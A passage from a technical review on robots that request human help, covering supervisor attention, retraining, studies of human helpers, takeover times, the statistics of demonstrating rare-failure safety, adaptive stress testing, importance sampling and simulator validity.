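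Someone else can check whether supervisors are still watching by reviewing recordings of runs without interventions, or by staging faults and timing the supervisors' responses. Liu and colleagues report one average reaction time, but no figures for each round that would show a decline in attention.

If the robot requests the interventions, developers also need to count failures that occurred without a request. Random checks, like those in ASkDAgger, can find some of them. On a simulated running task, PAINT (Xie and colleagues) needed about 750 resets to reach its final performance, about as many as a version that received the correct label at every step. This suggests that PAINT's low number of resets on that task did not come from failing to detect when it was stuck.

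Software can also take over the supervisor's work. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning system decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, with a person as backup. Human interventions could then fall even if the policy needs as much correction as before, so developers would have to count the software's interventions as well as the human ones.

### What retraining does to earlier test results

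Sirius trains a new policy in every round. Amin and colleagues also restart from the same pretrained model each time, because they found this helped avoid drift. In both cases, earlier test results apply to a policy the robot no longer uses.

Retraining can improve a policy in one respect and worsen it in another. After one round of retraining, Amin and colleagues' robots succeeded more often at assembling boxes but completed fewer per hour. Hourly output rose only after the second round, to twice the original level. An improved average can also hide new failures. If the old policy failed on 5 of 100 test cases and the new one fails on 3, those 3 may be cases that the old policy handled correctly.

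Saunders and colleagues observed a severe form of this in Pong. After a program had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 30% as training continued, so a test run when the probability was low would have missed the problem. When they stopped training and made the program always choose its preferred action, it attempted no catastrophic actions.

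Developers can reduce this risk by freezing each version, repeating the same tests case by case and recalibrating its failure detectors before deploying it. But frequent retraining leaves less time to gather evidence about any one version. If a fleet shares a policy, a fault that the tests miss can reach every robot in the next update.

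## Studies of the people who answer the requests

Designers often test request rules with helpers that answer at once and are usually right, because many of these helpers are computer programs. A person may be busy, need time to understand the scene, or make matters worse. A robot that doesn't account for this will overestimate the benefit of asking.

### Predicting whether help will be useful

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. The study took place at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Everyone saw the same recorded runs and could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much more the robot explored.

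The robot explored more after help from experienced or intermediate users than it did alone, but help from the 11 novices made no significant difference. The novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced users (6.8) and well above the intermediate users (4.2). In one tunnel, the robot did better without human help. Only five participants were experienced, so the figures for that group are rough.

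Jiang and colleagues used these data to train a rule for requesting help by offline reinforcement learning. The records covered 134 simulated episodes, with extra interventions from a computer model of the 27 participants. At each step, a neural network receives the robot's recent movements and progress, the time since its last alert, and maps of nearby obstacles. It estimates the long-term reward for alerting the supervisor and for carrying on, and the robot takes the option with the higher estimate. Because the network cannot try new alerts during training, the method lowers its reward estimates for choices that are rare in the records.

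The network also learns to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make after a person intervenes. Learning these predictions trains the part of the network that the alert decision also uses, but the predictions do not trigger alerts directly. In simulation, the robot explored less when the researchers left both predictions out of the training.

The reward depends on whether the explored area grows:

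| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The area grows during a step | +1 |
| The area does not grow during a step | −1 |
| The robot alerts, a person intervenes and the area grows | 6 to 11 |
| The robot alerts, a person intervenes and the area does not grow | −1 |
| The robot alerts, nobody intervenes and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
| The robot alerts, nobody intervenes and it stays stuck | +1 |

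The reward for successful help is 1 + 10/(1 + e^(−gain)), where the gain is the increase in explored area. A gain of 1 earns 8.3 and a gain of 5 earns 10.9; gains above 5 add almost nothing. The reward does not include damage or danger, so the policy learns when help speeds up exploration, which may not be when the robot is least safe.

In simulation, Jiang and colleagues compared the learned policy with three other rules. The first alerted if the robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. The second alerted when predicted progress was low without help and higher with it. The third was LinUCB, a simpler learning method that treats each decision separately. With simulated novices helping, the robot explored 217 square metres under the learned policy and between 190 and 206 under the other rules. With simulated experts, it explored 232 square metres under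 the learned policy and between 199 and 224 under the others.

The researchers also ran the simulator twice from each of 40 situations, once with human help and once without, which is rarely possible with a real robot. Help added 7.7 square metres of exploration on average, so at least some of the progress after an intervention was due to the help.

Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with fixed thresholds and one with the learned policy. Throughout, they had to check labels on photographs, so they could not watch the robot all the time.

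| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Seconds from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The differences in trust and recovery time were not statistically significant. Multiplying the averages suggests that about eight alerts per session led to progress with fixed thresholds and about seven with the learned policy, while alerts that led to no progress fell from about nine to four. The learned policy therefore seems to have reduced the workload mainly by making fewer needless requests.

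This is good evidence that a rule trained in simulation can reduce the demands on a real supervisor's attention, but weaker evidence about safety. Most participants were novices, and they did one task in one place. The logs did not allow a reliable comparison by type of failure, and none of the measures counted missed requests. The policy was also more likely to alert a person whose help it predicted would work. This avoids some pointless interruptions for novices, but a robot that is in danger and has a poor helper still needs a fallback, such as a safe stop.

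### Choosing when to interrupt

Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, studied a robot arm that picks up food for people who cannot feed themselves. They treat each bite as a contextual bandit problem, in which the robot sees a piece of food, chooses an action, and learns only whether that action worked. It can skewer the food in one of six ways or ask the user which to use. For each way, it estimates the chance of success and a margin of uncertainty. It asks when

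> optimistic estimate for the second-best action − pessimistic estimate for the best action > weight × predicted workload.

If the best action has an estimated success rate of 0.7 and the second-best 0.6, each with a margin of ±0.2, the left side is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the margins shrink to ±0.05, the left side falls to zero and the robot acts without asking for help.

The workload prediction came from an online study in which 106 people answered a robot's questions while doing other tasks. Fourteen had mobility limitations, and three were therapists simulating such limitations. Banerjee and colleagues then tested the rule on a real arm with 19 users, only one of whom had a mobility limitation. The robot mostly asked about banana slices, which are soft and difficult to pick up, and handled carrot and melon without help. Its success rate was 26% higher than when it never asked, and the users'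 workload rose 47% less than when it always asked.

In simulation, the robot asked for help with 87% of foods when it used workload data from people without limitations, and its average chance of success per attempt was 67%. With data from the people with limitations and the therapists, who found questions more tiring, it asked for help with 33% of foods and its chance of success was 34%. The lower chance of success may be acceptable when the robot is handling fruit, but in a critical system a similar rule could make a robot take more risks because its supervisor is tired.

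Busy people may also refuse to help. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (2021), Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues had 140 people do jobs in a virtual office while a robot asked them for directions. People helped correctly 29% of the time, clicked "can't help" 21% of the time and ignored the robot 45% of the time. The researchers modelled how likely a person is to help based on how busy the person is, how often the robot has asked before, and how helpful the person generally is.

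The model's published parameters give a person of average helpfulness a 49% chance of helping during free time. If the person has barely enough time to help and still finish their own job, the chance is 24% when the robot asks on one encounter in five and 11% when it asks every time. In a test with 100 new participants, a robot using the full model asked less often than robots using simpler models and received slightly more help, though people still turned down about half its requests. Paid supervisors should respond more reliably than these volunteers, but they may also be busy with other work when a robot asks.

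### One supervisor for several robots

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a few supervisors among many robots that share a policy. Their algorithm gives every robot a priority score and sends help first to robots that have stopped and need a reset, then to those for which the policy is most uncertain, and then to those at greatest risk of having to stop. For an initial period, however, it leaves stopped robots idle so that the supervisors can teach. This may be efficient in a warehouse, but a car stopped in traffic could not wait that long.

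Hoque and colleagues measured successes per unit of human time. With 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, their algorithm achieved up to 8.8 times as many as the alternatives, but the supervisors were trained networks, not people. With four real robot arms and two people, the algorithm was only slightly better. One reason was that a person may choose any of several equally good actions, which makes the policy look uncertain when it does not need help. The researchers also assume that supervisors understand every scene perfectly and can switch between robots without delay.

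Later estimates suggest that one person has enough time to help many robots. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a single robot needed on four tasks and calculates that ten such robots would occupy 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time. These averages do not set an upper limit on how long a robot may wait. If the robots ask at random times, more than a quarter of requests at the highest workload will arrive while the operator is helping another robot.

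Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested how people handle simultaneous requests for help. Twenty-three people with no experience of remote operation guided one to four simulated cars through roadworks within two minutes. They drew a path with the mouse, placed waypoints, or chose among paths the car suggested. As the number of cars rose from one to four, participants left more requests unresolved, and stopped cars waited longer for instructions. The average workload score rose from 5.5 to 9.5 out of 20.

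Choosing among suggested paths took the least work and kept cars waiting the shortest time. But this method only works if the car can still suggest a good path. If the policy's interpretation of the scene is wrong, all its suggestions may be wrong too. The experiment also left out radio delays, and the cars avoided collisions by themselves, so the results probably make remote assistance look better than it is.

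Dividing the work between a remote operator and someone on site may help. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve learning robots. One takes remote control when needed, while the other walks the floor, watches the robots and resets them. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) tested a method that assigns each failure of a nursing robot to either a remote or a local operator. Pairs of participants completed their tasks faster with it. Both arrangements still need spare capacity for when several robots fail together, as they might after a faulty update to a shared policy.

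### What long quiet periods do to supervisors

Better policies ask for help less often, which leaves their supervisors with less practice. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Automation takes over routine control and leaves people the cases that designers could not automate. Manual skills and the ability to recall how the process behaves both fade without use. When the automation fails, something unusual has probably happened, so the operator needs more skill than usual, even though their skills may have faded.

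Operators also lose track of the current situation. Bainbridge notes that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over manual control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to a sudden alarm has to decide with much less information.

Watching continuously is not a realistic solution. Bainbridge cites experiments from the 1940s and 1950s showing that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes, and a decline is more likely when the events to detect are rare. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes how drivers whose attention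 has declined are also likely to turn to something other than driving.

A robot that asks for help removes much of this burden. Bainbridge recommends automatic alarms for rare events, but asks who will notice when the alarm system is not working properly. A robot has the same kind of failure when it does not ask for help it needs. People tend to rely too much on automation that has worked well for a long time, so a supervisor is least likely to notice a missed request from a robot that rarely asks for help. Participants in the Spot trial said that alerts reduced their need to watch the robot, but this also means that fewer people would notice a problem that did not trigger a request.

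The trial does not show how well people respond after a long wait, because the learned policy alerted them about once a minute. Suppose a supervisor looks after ten robots that each ask for help once an hour. If better policies cut this to once every ten hours, the supervisor receives one request an hour instead of ten. An employer could restore the old rate by assigning the supervisor 100 robots, but the supervisor would then have to keep track of 100 scenes. The remaining requests would probably also be harder, since the policies would handle the easy cases.

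### How quickly and how well people take over

The most detailed measurements come from drivers of self-driving cars that can ask them to take over. Across the studies in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to do so. Individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and demanding side tasks tended to make drivers slower. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds and 660 metres in 19.79 seconds.

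People who respond quickly to a request can still respond poorly. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) notes that drivers who take over quickly from an automated car can brake abruptly, swerve and leave smaller safety margins, and that long automated drives with little to do can make drivers sleepy and less ready to take over. In studies reviewed in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice but most safely with seven, and they were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30 seconds. A robot that asks for help three seconds before trouble may therefore get a quick response from someone who does not yet understand what is happening.

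Some cars request a takeover much later than that. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles in situations where their lane-keeping failed. On average, the request came 0.56 seconds before one car left its lane and 0.47 seconds before the other did. Hardly any driver relying on the request could have responded in time.

A remote operator starts with less information than a driver in the seat. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) said that the operator must first connect to the vehicle and assess the situation. Colley and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that it is unsafe to expect a remote person to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds, and that the vehicle should be travelling below 10 mph (16 km/h) or have pulled over already. Bainbridge similarly concluded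 that if a failure in an industrial plant develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

### Keeping supervisors ready

One way to address these problems is to send context with each request, such as what the robot was trying to do, why it stopped and what surrounds it. In an earlier project that Colley and colleagues describe, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks. They complained that they could not see all around the vehicle and did not know when it could drive itself again. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), most people helped a robot in difficulty, but some did not because they had not fully understood its request. These reports show that missing context causes problems, but they do not measure how much a better display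 improves decisions after hours without a request. Context from the robot's own sensors can also repeat the mistake that led to the request.

Bainbridge also suggests practice, through a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, regular work on a simulator. She warns against creating artificial failures in the working system, because operators would stop trusting it. Because a simulator cannot reproduce unknown faults, she also recommends teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems. These proposals are based on reasoning rather than measured results. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, experienced users gave better help than novices, which fits the idea that practice matters, but the two groups also differed in background.

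With ASkDAgger and ConformalDAgger, the robot makes some requests at random to find errors that it did not notice. These requests might also keep the supervisor in practice when the robot seldom needs help, because they involve real decisions and nobody has to fake a failure. The experiments with the two methods measured what the robot learned from the answers, but not whether the supervisor stayed in practice.

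Employers can also rotate supervisors so that nobody watches a quiet screen for long. The evidence for this comes from the vigilance experiments, not from trials with people supervising robots. Rotation also has a drawback, because each new person has to learn what the robots are doing. The floor operators in *HELP* watch the same robots for long periods, which, according to the paper, gives them a deep understanding of the policy's behaviour. A 20-minute watch might suit the limits of attention, but it is hardly longer than the time Bainbridge's plant operators spent getting ready to take over. Shifts would therefore need to overlap, which would use up some of the labour that the robots were meant to save. Bainbridge expected burdens of this kind, and thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

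## Testing: how many trials it takes, and what simulation adds

A developer with a trained policy, a rule for requesting help and practised supervisors still has to show that the combination is safe enough to use. The direct way is to run the robot many times and count the failures. When failures are rare, this takes more trials than most people expect, because a system can pass every trial in a test and still have a fairly high failure rate.

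### What a clean record rules out

If a robot fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A robot that fails 10% of the time gets through eight trials without failing 43% of the time, so eight clean trials can hardly distinguish it from a perfect robot. By the usual convention, a clean record rules out a failure rate only if a robot with that rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out is the solution of

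> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than about 30 trials the limit is close to 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The first row applies to a surgical robot built at Johns Hopkins University. One of its networks plans in words and issues instructions, including corrections after a mistake, and another turns the instructions into movements. *SRT-H* reports that the robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders, outside the body and without human help. It performed only part of a gallbladder removal, as Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) explains. This is impressive evidence that a learned policy can do the work, but a robot that failed almost one time in three could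 have achieved the same record. Surgical robots have since operated on living bodies, as *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes for keyhole appendix surgery, and the same limit applies there. Even HIL-SERL's 100 successes in 100 attempts at inserting a memory card are consistent with a 3% failure rate.

One failure raises the limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. These limits hold only if the trials resemble the conditions of use. For example, testing a robot on eight healthy gallbladders would provide almost no information about how it would perform on an inflamed one.

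Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the formula to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. If the fleet caused deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet was no worse in that respect.

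Fleets have grown since then. According to company figures cited by IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute, Waymo's cars drove about 39 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. At that scale 275 million miles is achievable, but the cars drive most of those miles after the company has decided to put them into service.

Reliability targets are stricter in aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight-control software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that rate, testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Even the looser target of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours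 of testing without a failure. A robot that flies passengers might need this level of reliability, which is far more than a robot needs to fold laundry.

### Why missed requests take longer to measure

Suppose a robot needs help in one of every 10,000 attempts at a task. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of the requests it ought to make, the developer needs about 3/0.01 = 300 attempts that require help, all without a miss, and therefore about three million attempts altogether. At ten minutes each, these would take one robot 57 years, or 100 robots seven months, running without a break. If the robot misses one request, the total rises to about 4.7 million attempts.

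If a robot needs help in one episode out of 10,000 and fails to ask in 1% of those, it misses one request per million episodes. Showing directly that a robot fails less than once in a million episodes takes three million episodes, as many as showing that it misses fewer than 1% of the requests it needs to make. A request rule can therefore make a robot much safer without making its safety any easier to demonstrate.

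Reviewers also have to find the 300 episodes. The log records every request the robot makes, but an episode in which it needed help and carried on without asking may look like any other if, by luck, no accident followed. A reviewer who watched a random 1% of the three million recordings would see only about three of the 300 episodes.

The developer could instead stage 300 difficult episodes within a few weeks by jamming doors, moving cameras and hiding objects. This is worth doing because a robot that misses many staged cases is clearly not ready. But a clean result covers only the difficulties the developer thought of, in the proportions they chose.

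### Retraining and the supply of new surprises

All three million episodes have to come from the same policy. If a fleet completes 500,000 episodes a month and its policy is retrained every month, each version is used in only about 50 episodes that need help. Even if the robots ask for help in all 50, the miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. Years of operation do not lower that limit unless the developer can argue that results from earlier versions still apply to the current one.

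One argument is that reliability improves predictably as engineers find and fix faults. Butler and Finelli tested this idea on data from a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

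Adding a second, separately built system does not avoid the problem either. If three programs vote and each fails once in 10,000 hours, independent failures would bring down the system about three times in 100 million hours. But if two of them actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability more than 300-fold. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. A robot's policy and its failure detector might also fail together, especially if they learned from the same data. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

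The robot's surroundings also cause new failures. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), compares serious crashes to lottery prizes. Someone who studied a million tickets would probably never see the top prize, although it matters more than all the small ones. Driving has a long tail, a huge number of situations that are each very rare but together common enough to matter.

How much test driving can improve safety depends on the shape of the tail, meaning how surprises are spread across rare kinds of situation. Suppose that in each of two cities, a car meets a situation it can't handle once every 1,000 miles. The first city has ten kinds of such situation, each occurring once in 10,000 miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles. In ten million miles of test driving in the first city, engineers would see each kind about 1,000 times and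 could fix them all. In the second city, they would see only about 9,500 kinds over the same distance, and fixing every one would reduce the rate of surprises by less than a tenth. Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that, for this reason, repeatedly driving, failing and fixing might never reach acceptable safety.

Many of the rare situations involve only ordinary things. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is leaning on the pole. But if a road worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. Koopman's team found that an early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or roadworks.

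The two-cities calculation assumes that fixing one kind of situation does not help with the others. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is often true because each rare problem differs in kind from the rest. When a commenter objected that the big technology companies build extremely complex software by fixing problems as they arise, the response was that their software is full of bugs and does not have to be highly reliable. Learned policies might do better than the calculation suggests, since one new example can improve a network's behaviour in many similar cases. But Koopman points out that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the case it was meant for, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

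A robot that asks for help does not need to handle every rare situation by itself, but it must recognise when it is in one. Koopman calls recognising this "far from a solved problem".

### What earlier evidence can save

The 3/n limit is based only on the trials, but engineers also know how earlier versions performed, what the design reviews found and how similar robots have fared. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. Engineers use it to assign a probability to each possible failure rate before testing, then update those probabilities with every trial.

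Suppose earlier evidence makes an engineer 90% sure that a request rule practically never misses. The remaining 10% is the chance that it misses 1% of the requests it should make. A rule of the second kind would get through 75 episodes that need help without a miss with probability 0.99^75 = 0.47. After 75 clean episodes, the chance that the rule is a bad one is therefore

> (0.10 × 0.47) / (0.10 × 0.47 + 0.90) = 0.05.

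The test needs 75 such episodes instead of 300, which reduces the total from three million episodes to 750,000. An engineer who was only 50% sure at the start would need 293 such episodes, almost as many as the original 300.

The saving is real only if the 90% is justified. If 50% was the right starting point, 75 clean episodes would leave a 32% chance that the rule was bad. The evidence for the 90% therefore has to come from outside the trials and apply to the present policy in the present setting. A long record on familiar tasks justifies a strong belief only about those tasks, but missed requests occur mainly on unfamiliar ones. Butler and Finelli make the related objection that experiments can check a model of reliability only where failures are frequent enough to observe, so a belief about one failure in a billion hours always depends on extrapolation.

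### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of trials at once, and nobody gets hurt when one goes wrong. Running it at random is still wasteful, since nearly all the trials will be uneventful. Adaptive stress testing makes the simulator search for failures, and for the most likely ones in particular. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the procedure:

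1. The tester chooses the disturbances that the search may control, such as wind, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles, and gives each a realistic probability.
2. A search program picks a disturbance at every time step, and the simulator calculates how the system under test responds.
3. At each step, the program receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as its reward. At the end it receives a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty for how far the system was from failing.
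4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the program's choices to increase the total, and the process repeats.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program selects failures that are more likely to happen. Suppose one path to a crash requires a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and another requires three mild disturbances in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 20, or 1 in 8,000 together. The program will select the second, which is 125 times as likely and more useful to an engineer.

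Lee and colleagues searched for failures in simulations of ACAS X prototypes. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft are about to collide. In 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the search found 18 in which they could come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. These encounters were already likely to lead to failures, and the search was designed to find them, so 18 in 100 is not an accident rate. In random simulations of about six million encounters, the estimated chance of such a near-collision was 1.7 in 10,000, about 20% lower than with the older system. In one encounter between three aircraft, the search found that the system could tell all three to fly at the same vertical rate, which left them on course to meet. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

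A second version of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only the new one fails. In ten of 2,700 encounters, aircraft nearly collided under ACAS X but not under the older system, and all ten encounters were very unlikely in practice. The same comparison would suit a robot whose policy changes with every round of retraining.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simple simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the car's sensor errors. In one scenario, it exposed a real fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they had stepped off the kerb. In the other two, the pedestrian turned towards the car and was to blame for the collision, so the result gave the designer nothing to fix. Searching with a neural network took at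 most a million simulator steps per scenario, while an older search method took between 1.9 million and 1.6 billion.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) confirms that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to find the same types repeatedly. When knowledge about driving was built into the search, it found a wider range of failures. A tester could also define the failure as a missed request and have the program look for likely situations in which the robot is heading for trouble and does not ask for help. Such situations may exist even if the search finds none, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, an unsuccessful search cannot distinguish a safe encounter from one with a failure it did not find.

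### Estimating how often rare failures occur

Stress testing finds failures but does not measure how often they happen. Importance sampling estimates that frequency by making rare events more common in the simulator and then correcting the result for the change. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of a car following another that may brake abruptly.

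Suppose the leading car brakes hard in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car behind hits it in 10% of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is one in 100,000. The tester now makes the leading car brake hard in half of all simulated encounters. That is 5,000 times too often, so each crash counts as only 1/5,000 = 0.0002 of a crash. In 1,000 encounters there will be about 500 hard stops and 50 crashes, and the estimate is

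> 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

Random simulation would need about five million encounters for an equally precise estimate. If a tester used the same method to make the robot need help in half of all simulated episodes, it would take 600 episodes to get the 300 required cases, instead of three million.

The correction is accurate only if the assumed probabilities are. If real drivers brake hard five times as often as the tester assumed, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. For missed requests, the tester would have to know which kinds of trouble a robot meets and how often, which is hard when there is a long tail of rare problems.

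Importance sampling also becomes inefficient when a simulation contains many independent choices, as traffic simulations do. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) address this in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* by using the fact that most crashes involve only one or two vehicles over a short period. Their simulator lets nearly all the surrounding cars drive normally and changes the behaviour of selected ones at critical moments, for example by making one cut in sharply. The importance-sampling correction applies only to those moments.

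Feng and colleagues modelled normal driving on recordings of real drivers on highways near Ann Arbor, Michigan, including about 14,000 lane changes. They tested two simulated driving systems and obtained the same crash rates as ordinary simulation, with several orders of magnitude fewer test miles. The recordings covered only dry roads in daylight, so the rates apply to those conditions. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues estimate the probability of dangerous events in a similar way, but with a different sampling method, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*.

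Researchers at the University of Michigan later put a real car on a test track and surrounded it with virtual traffic trained to create dangerous moments. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), this made testing thousands of times faster. A thousandfold reduction would cut Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 275,000, which one car could drive in about 15 months. The result would still depend on the virtual drivers making dangerous moves as often as real ones do.

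### From simulated results to real ones

Feng and colleagues compared their simulated traffic with the recordings and found very similar speeds and distances between cars. Two widely used traffic models produced clearly unnatural patterns. A later simulator that learns its traffic from data, described in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, also reproduced the rate, types and severity of real crashes in a complex urban setting. This is stronger evidence, because a simulator can get ordinary driving right and crashes wrong. But those were human drivers' crashes, and the paper acknowledges that people may behave differently around a driverless car. The match therefore does not show that the simulator would predict how often a driverless car crashes.

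Robots that handle objects are harder to simulate, because small errors in the simulated friction or shape can change whether a grasp holds. The space-debris arm that Farrell and colleagues describe ran into limits on real hardware that had not appeared in simulation. The failure detectors *SAFE* and FAIL-Detect also coped worse with new tasks or changed scenes on real robots than in simulation. These comparisons are imperfect because the simulated and real tests differed, but they give no reason to assume that a request rule tuned in simulation will work equally well on a real robot.

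Developers of robots and cars have recently started using learned world models as an alternative to hand-built simulators. A world model is a network trained on recordings to predict what the sensors will register after a given action. The policy receives an image and chooses an action, the world model generates the next image, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Developers don't have to program physical details such as the friction of a towel. However, the world model can be wrong in the same unfamiliar situations as the policy, particularly if both learned from the same recordings. If nearly all the recorded grasps succeeded, the world model may generate a successful grasp where a real gripper would slip, and the policy would pass a test it should have failed.

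A few real trials can correct many simulated ones if the tester runs both from the same starting conditions. The estimate is

> real success rate ≈ average over all simulated trials + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired trials.

For example, a robot might succeed in 90% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 other trials, each run both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds 88 times in the simulator and 82 times in reality. The simulator therefore overestimates success by 6 points, and the corrected estimate is 90 − 6 = 84%. If the simulated and real results differ in ten of the 100 trials, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for the real trials alone. Matching that precision without simulation would take about 50 more real trials. A better simulator, whose results differed from reality in only two trials, would reduce the standard error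 to about 1.4 points and save far more real trials.

The 3/n limit also applies to checking the simulator against the real robot, which matters when failures are rare. Suppose the two agree in all of 300 paired trials. The simulator could still be wrong in up to 1% of cases, and those might include every case in which the real robot fails to ask for help when it should. Ten million clean simulated runs would then not establish a failure rate as low as one in a million, because the real robot could still fail in ways the simulator does not reproduce.

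### What the simulator leaves out

Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-car company May Mobility, gives the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball (Tech Brew, 2026). A stress test like that of Koren and colleagues could not find this case, because its search controls only how pedestrians move and how large the sensor errors are. Developers could now add a disco ball to the simulator, but they can't add objects that nobody has thought of. A learned world model may produce some unexpected situations by itself, because it can combine familiar things in new ways. However, nobody knows how likely those situations are in reality, or whether the model has predicted their consequences correctly.

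Simulators also tend to leave out realistic human responses. Lee and colleagues simulated pilots who obeyed every instruction perfectly, five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one. Real drivers respond to takeover requests much less predictably. In another of Farrell and colleagues' cases, a robot hands a table leg to a person and should let go only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. Simulating this requires a believable model of all three.

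The simplification can change the result more than the request rule does. Take a robot that asks for help in 99% of the episodes that need it. If the simulated helper is always right, 1% of those episodes end in failure. If real helpers give a wrong or late answer 5% of the time, the figure is

> 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.06,

or six times as high. Reducing missed requests to zero would lower it only to 5%. A developer can measure the helpers' error rate by sending simulated requests to real supervisors, but showing that it is below 1% takes another 300 answers without a mistake. The supervisors would also have to give those answers under working conditions, after hours in which nothing happened, and without knowing which requests were tests.

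## Mathematical proof and runtime safeguards

Trials and simulations check one situation at a time, but a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many. To verify a neural network, engineers choose a region of inputs, such as every combination of speed from 0 to 10 m/s and distance from 5 to 50 metres. They then try to prove that the output stays within stated bounds for every input in that region.

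### A proof by hand

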